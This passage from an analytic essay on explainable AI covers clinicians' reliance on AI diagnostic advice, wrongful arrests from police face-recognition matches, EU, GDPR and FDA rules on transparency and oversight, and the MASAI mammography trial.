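Rejecting correct advice, or under-reliance, lowered diagnostic performance more than following wrong advice did, and it was associated with high uncertainty. The annotations reduced under-reliance. They also improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Under-reliance can occur only when there is advice to reject, so the reduction in under-reliance does compare explained with unexplained advice.

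The finding arises partly because, when 80 per cent of the advice is right, people have four times as many opportunities to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. In the invented example, supervisors without explanations accept 30 per cent of the wrong advice and reject only 15 per cent of the right advice, yet under-reliance causes 12 errors and over-reliance only 6. A hospital that wants fewer errors overall should therefore worry about under-reliance when its model is good, although a patient whose scan the model has misread still depends on the doctor's willingness to disagree with it.

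In the trial's best-known result, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated AI advice as without AI. For a doctor who gets 80 per cent of such scans right unaided, this would raise accuracy to 88 per cent (from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 7.36 to 1). The result leaves out the scans on which the advice was wrong. It also does not measure how much the annotations added, because it compares annotated advice with no AI rather than with unannotated advice.

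Nicolson and colleagues also found more under-reliance than over-reliance. Their participants estimated a number, so advice could be close without being exactly right. They therefore classed a decision as under-reliance when the participant did not rely on the model although its estimate was better than the participant's own, and as over-reliance when the participant relied on a worse one. To measure how far people moved towards the model, they used the weight of advice:

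weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

For example, a sonographer who first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213 gives the advice a weight of 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, which was not a significant change. With explanations, under-reliance was still more than twice as common as over-reliance. The participants' average error with explanations was 14.3 days, compared with 9.4 for the model, so they would have done better on average by accepting its estimates.

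This result is uncomfortable for human supervision in general. Supervisors can add something only by sometimes departing from the model, and doing so causes harm unless they choose the right occasions. The prototypes were supposed to help them choose, but the share of decisions with appropriate reliance rose only from 65.8 to 69.2 per cent, which could be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

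Expertise explains part of the variation. In Xu and colleagues' study, wrong advice hardly lowered the accuracy of primary care physicians, whichever explanation they saw. Written reasons had helped lay people most but were the least helpful format for the physicians. The physicians were most accurate when they saw only the answer, though their confidence matched their accuracy better when they saw written reasons. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians use an explanation to check an existing opinion, while lay people use it to form one.

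However, the physicians may have been less resistant to wrong advice than they appeared. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, because they could name any disease and had only a photograph. A physician who would have been wrong anyway can adopt the model's wrong diagnosis without losing accuracy, so the measure would miss most cases of over-reliance. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the model more than the physicians did, which is better evidence for the role of expertise.

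Other experiments also suggest that people who know the task less well respond more to explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine read eight chest X-rays. Annotations helped the non-radiologists but did not significantly improve the radiologists' performance. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could measure only the benefit of following it. In the melanoma experiment, lay people who never successfully overruled wrong advice had started out less accurate than the rest (65.8 per cent compared with 72.5 per cent). The people with the most to gain from a model may therefore be the least able to notice its mistakes. However, Chanda and colleagues found no link between dermatologists' years of experience and how much the explanations helped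 them.

The type of explanation probably matters too. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and named concepts look more promising than heat maps. In one study of prostate scans, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly. In another, ten radiologists found no more lesions with heat maps than without them. In a third study, seven radiologists using interactive explanations based on concepts scored suspicious areas more accurately.

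The evidence is too thin to recommend one type of explanation over another. The strongest study in favour of examples compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heat map. Its 118 participants reported understanding, trusting and liking the counterfactual images more, but these were ratings from non-experts. The prototypes in the sonography study, which were also examples, had no clear effect, and the similar images in the melanoma experiment misled lay people slightly more than Grad-CAM did.

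More detailed explanations do not always lead to better decisions. The 28 clinicians in the breast cancer study did best with the simplest display. In an earlier melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists saw every sign that the model had detected, including doubtful ones, and the explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. In the 2025 study, dermatologists saw only the sign that the model was most confident about. The model was also more accurate in that study, so the shorter explanation may not be the only reason for the better result.

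Whether the explanation makes the advice easier to check may matter more. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, or when people earned money for correct answers. They did not help when following the explanation was as hard as doing the task. An annotation on a brain scan makes the advice fairly easy to check, since a doctor can look at the marked spot and see whether there is blood. A heat map over a hazy lung does not, because the radiologist still has to decide whether the haze is pneumonia.

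An experiment outside imaging shows that explanations do not always increase over-reliance. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, people judged job applicants with advice from a model. Heat maps made them follow correct advice more often without making them follow incorrect advice more often, but their overall performance did not improve.

Finally, the harm done by agreeing with a model depends on how accurate the model is. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, deliberately used a model that had done well on its test set but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. They showed 40 radiographers and 54 students X-rays of arms and hands, with Grad-CAM maps and the model's diagnosis. The feedback improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong.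 Participants came to trust the model less during the study, but its mistakes still misled them.

### Remedies

The most widely recommended remedy for over-reliance on a model is to have supervisors commit to a judgement before they see its advice. Supervisors who see the advice first may look mainly for signs that support it. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of rule, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, can reduce over-reliance.

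Xu and colleagues directly tested whether the order of advice and decision affects accuracy. They randomly assigned half of their participants to decide before seeing the advice. The others saw the advice first, made a decision, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was practically the same in both orders for lay people. It did not differ detectably for the physicians either, but the margin of error was wide, from about 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other.

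The order seemed to affect how people reached that accuracy. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the proportion who were right only when the model was right was 19 percentage points higher if the advice came first. Lay people showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians decide before seeing the model's advice. This seems sensible because it preserves independent judgement, although it did not measurably raise accuracy.

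Committing to a judgement before seeing the model's also does little about under-reliance. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals gave their own diagnosis and then saw the model's, in areas such as knee scans, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 points. Appropriate reliance remained well below 50 per cent, and ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study also recorded their own judgement first, but the weak model still misled them.

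Committing first can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In the invented example, suppose it makes supervisors with explanations less willing to follow any advice, so that they follow 40 per cent of wrong advice instead of 60, but also 86 per cent of right advice instead of 92. Per 100 decisions, errors from following wrong advice fall from 12 to 8, but errors from rejecting right advice rise from 6.4 to 11.2, so total accuracy falls from 81.6 to 80.8 per cent. A hospital might still prefer this if over-reliance causes the worse injuries. To reduce both kinds of error, supervisors have to become better at telling right advice from wrong.

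Two small studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues tried to improve that skill. In one, ten clinicians saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than when they saw a single prediction, and their trust depended more on whether the model was right. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map and had to make the comparison themselves. Their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. Only these two of the six safety studies found a benefit, and larger trials would need to confirm it.

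Listing alternatives is not enough. The list of five diagnoses in the radiology experiment resembles what doctors do themselves, but it raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over no AI, which was not significant. Spitzer and colleagues also found that it made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. GPT-4's first choice was right in only 65 per cent of cases in this format. For the woman with the eye tumour, the list gave reasons for and against five conditions, but melanoma was not among them.

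Another proposal is to show how confident the model is. This takes almost no extra work, and Chapagai and colleagues found that confidence was better than heat maps at identifying a chest X-ray model's errors. But lay people in the melanoma experiment saw the model's confidence in every condition, and their accuracy still fell by 14.6 points when the model gave a wrong answer without an explanation. A confidence score helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong and the supervisor takes the score into account.

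Xu and colleagues also suggest asking for a second human opinion whenever the advice substantially changes a clinician's first assessment. Clinicians would have to record that assessment before seeing the advice, and the extra work would be focused on the cases where the model had the most influence. This would not catch clinicians who wrongly reject good advice, because their assessment does not change. A hospital could cover those cases by also asking for a second opinion when the clinician and the model still disagree. The second reader would have to judge the image before seeing either answer, or the model's explanation could persuade them too.

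## What the law and the people affected can demand

A patient or a suspect usually has no say in whether a doctor or a police officer relies on a model, but suffers much of the harm if the model is wrong. The fourth premise of the argument for transparency is therefore that the people a decision affects have a claim to reasons for it. Police face recognition is a good test case because an error can put an innocent person in jail, and because courts and inspectors have looked closely at how such errors happen.

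### Reasons that a person can contest

The practical argument for giving reasons is that the person affected often knows something the decision-maker does not. A man who learns that the police suspect him of presenting a forged cheque at a certain bank on a certain day can show that he was somewhere else. If they tell him only that a computer identified him, he has no specific claim to dispute. The moral argument, which applies even when the decision is correct, is that a state that locks people up without a reason they could dispute is not treating them as people who can reply.

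Juries are an awkward counterexample. In English and American criminal trials, they normally convict without giving reasons, and few people think this alone makes a conviction illegitimate. A defender of the premise can answer that the defendant heard the evidence and had a chance to challenge it. This is a good answer, but it narrows the premise to the claim that the defendant needs access to the grounds for the decision, not an account of how the jurors reasoned.

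Discussions of explainable AI often run together three things that a suspect might ask for:

- An explanation of the model describes how it produced its output, for example which parts of two faces made their similarity score high.
- A justification of the decision gives the facts and rules that entitled the police to act. For an arrest in the United States, the facts must amount to probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime.
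- A record states who ran the search, which photograph they used, what the software returned, who compared the faces and what else they checked.

Even an exact explanation of a similarity score cannot justify an arrest, because a person can look like the offender without having committed the crime. The suspect's fingerprints at the scene could justify an arrest, even if nobody can explain the score that first led the police to the suspect. A record of the investigation may show that nobody checked anything, which would help the suspect prove that the arrest was wrong.

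### How a face search works

Police usually start with a still from a security camera, called the probe image. Software finds the face, rotates and crops it to a standard position, and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Training rewards the network for producing similar vectors for photographs of the same person and different vectors for different people. As in the X-ray model, the individual numbers don't correspond to named features.

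The software then compares the probe's vector u with the vector v of every photograph in a database, such as a collection of mugshots. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. Suppose each vector has only two numbers and a length of 1, and the probe is (0.6, 0.8). The database holds three people, with vectors (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their similarities to the probe are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. The first person heads the list of candidates even if none of the three committed the crime, because sorting always puts somebody first.

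A threshold can leave the list empty when every score is low, but large databases contain close lookalikes. If each unrelated person has a probability f of scoring above the threshold, and these chances are independent, then the chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million, the chance is about 10 per cent for a database of 100,000 people, 63 per cent for a million and more than 99.99 per cent for ten million.

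Suppose police run 100 searches of the database of a million people. The culprit is in the database in 50 of them, and the software ranks the culprit first in 45. In each of the other 55 searches, the chance that at least one innocent person scores above the threshold is 63 per cent, so an innocent person ranks first in about 35 of them. Of the roughly 80 people ranked first, about 35 are innocent, even though they all have high scores.

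### From a score to an arrest

Robert Dillon's case shows what can happen when officers read a similarity score as a probability of guilt. In August 2024, police arrested Dillon, accusing him of trying to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, an employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run grainy surveillance photographs through a face recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph out of a lineup, and police obtained a warrant based on the possible match and the identification.

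Hoodline's *AI mix-up in Jacksonville Beach slaps Pinellas sheriff with wrong-arrest lawsuit* (2026) reports from court filings that a sergeant passed on the result as "a 93% match on facial features" and that the lead detective allegedly treated it as a near-certain identification. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Dillon, alleges that the detective's warrant application omitted, among other things, the poor quality of the probe image, Dillon's denial, and physical features that differed from the suspect's. A query of licence-plate readers had also indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

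The lineup adds little independent support for the match. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the photographs, and a witness who remembered that man might well pick him for the same reason. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 80 per cent of the time, an ordinary innocent person 5 per cent of the time and a close lookalike 60 per cent of the time. In the invented searches, the odds that the first-ranked person is the culprit are 45 to 35, or a probability of 56 per cent. If innocent suspects were ordinary people, the witness's choice would multiply the odds by 80/5 and raise the probability to 95 per cent. Because they are lookalikes, it multiplies the odds by only 80/60 and raises the probability to 63 per cent.

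CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* links over a dozen arrests in recent years, including Dillon's, to the technology. This count includes only known cases and is a poor guide to the rate of error, since many suspects never learn that police ran a search. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another man whose arrest in the Jacksonville area cost him $45,000 and led to a court-ordered separation from his daughter. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report about it survived.

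### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his lawsuit against a detective in Florence. Osorio accuses the detective of relying solely on face recognition to identify him as the person who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he was not at the bank at the time. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which shields US officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law.

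The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not yet gone to trial. But the judge's reasoning bears directly on the fourth premise. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully described how he reached his conclusion. A detective can say "I ran one search and checked nothing else" without knowing anything about neural networks.

Police already had rules to this effect. A Kentucky League of Cities policy document for police (2025) states that a face search does not by itself establish probable cause, and Osorio's complaint describes a similar policy in Florence. According to a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a Nevada officer who had arrested a man named Killinger after a false match testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration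 and that there had been none.

A rule of this kind does little for a suspect if police hide their use of face recognition. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes a Maryland case in which a woman named Williams spent six months in jail after officers allegedly concealed from the court that they had relied on the technology. In Ohio, a trial court excluded evidence from a search after a detective had presented a match to the judge as an "identification". Defence lawyers argued in NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* that no one can rely on a match as a positive identification, but an appeals court reversed the exclusion in September 2025, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

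The legal scholar Perritt argues that ordinary criminal procedure is enough. Defendants should learn through pre-trial disclosure how the police used the technology, and should be able to challenge a computer's identification as they would an eyewitness's. The comparison is apt because no court can inspect an eyewitness's brain either, yet cross-examination can establish how far away the witness stood and how good the light was. But this remedy works only for defendants who know about the search, and it may come after months in jail. Perritt replies that anyone wrongly accused faces that delay, with or without face recognition. This is true, but a search of millions of people can bring under suspicion someone with no other connection to the crime.

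### The UK inspectorate and the government's plans

On 11 November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS) published a report on retrospective face recognition, which compares stored images after an event. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, gives the number of searches as 291,341.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays from the Guardian that some investigators did not know a facial recognition result was intelligence, which calls for further enquiries, and treated it as evidence. Some acted on possible matches without enough corroboration. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had uploaded images that were blurred or contained several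 faces, and that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In the formula above, f is higher for these groups, so their innocent members appear at the top of the list more often.

The report describes bad practice but does not show how common it is, and the system could still be useful if there were only a few such cases among hundreds of thousands of searches. However, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch complains that police do not log their use of the technology. Without a log, nobody can count the errors, and a suspect may never find out why the police became interested in them.

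A week before the report came out, the government announced new legislation. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it will create an independent watchdog that can ask a court to stop a force from using facial recognition. Developers will have to submit their systems to independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and ministers will write a legal code of practice that binds every force. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the law will give the police specific powers and obligations.

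The announcement mentions neither a duty to corroborate a match nor a right for suspects to learn of a search, although the code of practice could include both. It promises a new retrospective algorithm from 2027 that the Home Office calls highly accurate and free of bias. Better accuracy would help, but matches would still need corroboration. If f fell to one in 100 million, a search of ten million people would still have about a 10 per cent chance of returning an innocent person.

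### Whether a heat map would have helped

Software can produce a heat map for a face comparison by covering parts of the probe image and measuring how far the similarity falls. In Dillon's case, the map would probably have marked the eyes, nose and mouth. It could have been faithful, because the faces may have been similar. If so, the network found a similar face as its developers intended, without using a shortcut, and the police drew the wrong conclusion from the similarity. Seeing the map would have given a detective another reason to believe the match.

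A heat map might still catch an error if most of the similarity came from a cap or a second face in the picture. But an officer can see a cap, a blur or a second face by looking at the probe image. Bias against a group also rarely shows up in a single map. To find it, a tester has to compare error rates across thousands of people.

Dillon's detective would have benefited more from knowing how close the second candidate's score was, how often the software errs on images this grainy, and how many people it had compared. Corroborating evidence would have helped even more. The plate-reader query was already available, according to the complaint, and Osorio's whereabouts were enough to end the prosecution. CaraComp recommends four steps, none of which requires access to the network: police should check where the person was, look for other links to the scene, ask a second trained person to compare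 the faces, and record all of this.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include police face searches and most medical image software. The Act does not apply in Britain or the United States, but it is the most detailed attempt to make transparency and human oversight legal requirements.

| Article | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | A face search system must log when each search took place, the database it used, the images that led to a match and the people who verified the result. |
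| 13 | The provider must give the organization using the system instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and how to interpret its output. |
| 14 | The design must let supervisors understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. Two competent people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. |
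| 26 | When police search recorded images, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match, and must document each use in the police file. |
| 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects can ask the organization that made it to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. |

Article 13 comes closest to demanding an explanation of the model. It requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", where a deployer is the organization that uses the system. But the instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that a high-risk system may lack that ability. A court could read the general duty more strictly, but even then a deployer that knows the error rates can interpret a similarity score correctly without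 knowing how the network computed it.

The double check in Article 14 does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so a member state could exempt its police. Article 26 would still rule out an arrest like the one Osorio alleges, because it requires evidence besides the match. It does not specify how good that evidence must be, and police might argue that a lineup is enough.

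The Act's "right to explanation" usually refers to Article 86. Its wording concerns the system's role in the decision, so Dillon could ask whether a match had prompted the investigation and what else the police had relied on. It is unclear whether he could demand to know why the network scored his face highly. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as policing, credit and employment. A diagnostic X-ray model is normally classed as high-risk under a different part of the Act, as a medical device, so patients diagnosed with it do not get this right. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and may well do so for criminal investigations.

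These duties do not yet bind anyone in practice. The original start dates for high-risk systems were 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so its application is probably postponed too.

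### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The customer in that case wanted to know why a mobile phone operator had refused them a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment.

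The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a description of every computational step would not satisfy this duty, because the customer could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company might instead show how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

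This is the closest any of the three legal systems comes to a right to an explanation of a model. It requires more than accuracy figures, and the word "actually" rules out a plausible story unrelated to the calculation, but it does not require a company to use a model that people can read. The suggested explanation is also more useful for loan decisions than for face recognition. An applicant can pay off a debt, but Dillon would gain nothing from learning that a narrower nose would have lowered his score.

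The GDPR's right to an explanation applies mainly to decisions that a machine makes alone, which seems to exclude most systems with a human supervisor. It also does not cover criminal investigations. The Law Enforcement Directive restricts purely automated decisions by police, but its right of access includes no wording about the logic involved, so the right to an explanation is weaker for police decisions than for commercial ones.

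One EU judgment supports the argument for transparency more directly. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), on the screening of airline passengers, the Court of Justice held that the directive did not permit self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human review. The court added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective legal remedy. The judgment rested on the wording of that one directive and does not ban opaque models in general. But passenger screening may involve no crime scene, cheque or alibi to discuss, so a person may have only the model to contest when its output is the sole ground for suspicion.

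### Software that reads medical images in the United States

US law does reward one kind of medical software for showing its reasons, but excludes software that analyses images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Since 2016, a federal statute has exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.
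- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads a patient's chart and suggests a test, with a link to the supporting guideline, can meet all four criteria. A chest X-ray model fails the first, however good its explanations are, and so does a concept bottleneck model for melanoma, even though a doctor could follow its arithmetic. Developers therefore cannot avoid regulation by making image software interpretable. Image software may be treated differently because reviewing the basis of an image finding is much harder than checking a guideline.

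The FDA then regulates the software as a device. For programs that help detect and diagnose findings on radiology images, it requires a detailed description of the algorithm, including inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. It also requires tests of the software alone and of whether it improves readers' performance, and labelling that describes both. The developer therefore has to disclose a good deal about the system, but does not have to show why the network gave a particular patient a score of 0.87. Even the fourth condition for exempt software is less demanding than it sounds, because under FDA guidance developers can address it largely with a plain-language summary of the method, the data and the validation results.

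### When oversight is nominal

Many of these rules rely on a human to check the output. Critics object that this oversight can be nominal, with an officer signing the form after the software has in effect made the decision. The inspectorate's findings support this objection. Pete Fussey, a former police adviser on face recognition quoted by Bot Mutiny, points out that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet some investigators accepted the computer's suggestion without question. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that training and goodwill may not prevent this.

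A second reviewer helps less than it might seem. Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms a close lookalike 40 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will confirm an innocent person 16 per cent of the time. But if the second officer sees the first one's verdict and agrees with nine out of ten confirmations, the figure rises to 36 per cent. Even officers who work separately compare the same two similar faces, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

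Defenders of human oversight can reply that a nominal check is a badly designed one, and that a police investigator, unlike the radiologist with one film, can find evidence the model never had, such as a bank's security footage or a suspect's work rota. Courts can also consider how heavily the human relied on the model. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides. A detective who might lose qualified immunity also has a personal reason to investigate further.

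The reply is convincing only where someone tests the checks. A police force could mix in searches for people it knows are absent from the database and count how often officers still confirm a match. If they did so in 30 of 100 such searches, the force would know that its reviewers were accepting lookalikes, and it could use the log of who verified each match to see whether a few officers or all of them were making these errors.

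## Tested performance as an alternative to explanation

The main alternative to explaining computer vision software is testing how well it performs. For example, a police force can measure how often its officers accept a false match without knowing how the software compares faces. The fifth premise of the argument for transparency is that no other assurance does the same job as explanation, which is false if thorough testing is enough.

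### The case against requiring explanations

One argument compares models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still do not fully understand why lithium steadies patients' moods. But some treatments with convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons used to perform drastic operations for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. On this view, where medicine understands causes poorly, a careful test of results deserves more trust than an explanation of how something works, and a rule that favours readable models harms patients whenever the readable model is less accurate.

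A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Critics of opaque models often cite this as a dangerous fault that only inspection would reveal. Defenders of tested performance reply that the model was right about who would die under the usual care. They say it would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who could go home, but nobody had tested it for that. This is a fair reply, although somebody has to notice that the two tasks differ, which is easier when people can see the model's weights.

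Developers often explain an opaque algorithm by running a second procedure, such as one that draws heat maps. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that the second procedure is opaque too, so a doctor who doubts the algorithm has no better reason to believe the explanation. They propose instead "computational reliabilism", a theory of knowledge on which doctors are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for that can include comparisons with known answers, checks that the results are not an artefact of the model's assumptions, the record of earlier systems, and expert judgement.

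The objection to using a separate system to explain an opaque model proves less than it seems to. If good test results can justify trust in the opaque model, good results on tests of whether the explanations are faithful to that model could also justify trust in the explainer. The objection doesn't apply to a model that is interpretable by design, because such a model needs no separate explainer.

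Durán and Jongsma are also less hostile to transparency than their title suggests. They call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, but also claim that reliabilism does not require it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in a reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, that these claims are hard to reconcile. Durán and Jongsma's conclusion also covers only what doctors may believe. A reliable model might justify the belief that a premature baby is likely to develop a serious infection. Some doctors would then give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because they want to spare the baby the side effects, and the model's accuracy does not settle who is right.

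A narrower argument is that a good explanation would be valuable, but current methods cannot provide one for an individual patient's prediction. A doctor with one heat map cannot tell whether it accurately reflects how the model made its prediction, so the map may reassure the doctor without providing useful information. The chest X-ray maps that did not distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones are evidence for this view.

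Better explanation methods would affect the three arguments differently. A faithful explanation that helped doctors catch errors would answer the objection about individual patients. It would hardly affect the comparison with medicines, because its supporters would still reject any loss of accuracy. Durán and Jongsma could accept such an explanation as further evidence of reliability and still leave the choice of treatment to the doctor and patient.

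The need for an explanation also depends on the human's role. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman found the case against black-box systems compelling when the systems act autonomously, but not for every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

### What has to be tested

Without explanations, developers have to find by testing the faults that an explanation might have revealed. Measuring accuracy on images held back from training will miss many of these faults. A developer would need at least five kinds of evidence.

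| Step | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the unchanged model on images from other hospitals | shortcuts peculiar to the training hospitals | shortcuts that work everywhere, such as chest tubes |
| Score it separately for each patient group and scanner | poor results hidden by a good average | problems in groups that nobody recorded, or that are too small |
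| Have the intended users read cases with and without it | over-reliance and under-reliance | effects of real workloads, consequences and disease rates |
| Run a prospective trial, preferably randomised | harm to patients, whatever its cause | rare failures and later changes |
| Monitor it after release | decline as patients, scanners or software change | errors that nobody ever discovers |

The first step needs a fixed threshold as well as a fixed model. A model can rank patients well at a new hospital, and so keep its AUC, even if all its scores are lower than before. At the same threshold, it would then miss patients like those it used to flag.

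The second step needs large numbers of patients in each group. Suppose a model finds disease in 92 per cent of 900 diseased patients from one group and 62 per cent of 100 from another. Its overall sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it finds, is a respectable 89 per cent. With 100 patients, the smaller group's figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With only 10 patients, the margin would be about 30 points, and the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance.

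Monitoring matters because a model can become inaccurate when conditions change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to expect severe cancers in a district with a toxic factory. The factory closes five years later, but the model still overestimates the danger there, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. The overtreatment is hard to detect because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal it. But a readable model that listed the patient's district among its reasons might also have prompted someone to question its predictions.

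Few developers have gathered all this evidence. Fahad and colleagues found that most of the 24 medical imaging studies they reviewed looked back at existing data, and that monitoring after release had received little attention. None of the studies established that a system was ready for broad use. Most published models therefore have not had the thorough testing that could serve as an alternative to explanation.

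### The Swedish mammography trial

According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI assistance helps is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have evaluated it in randomised trials in both fields. The leading breast screening trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled almost 106,000 women at four sites in south-west Sweden in 2021 and 2022.

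In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the European standard. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1 per cent of examinations, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

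*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, reports the final results. These cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

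| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared. Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers at screening, with 44 per cent fewer readings and nearly the same number of false alarms.

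The result for interval cancers is less decisive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12 per cent fewer of them with AI, but the difference could be due to chance, since the ratio between the groups was 0.88 with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The trial showed this, but it did not establish a reduction.

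The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers, or 338 / (338 + 82) in the AI group. That group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for some of the other 65. Many of the rest would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have made the woman ill. Reassuringly, the lowest-grade growths confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, numbered three in each group. The trial's outcomes did not include deaths from breast cancer.

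### The head-CT reader study

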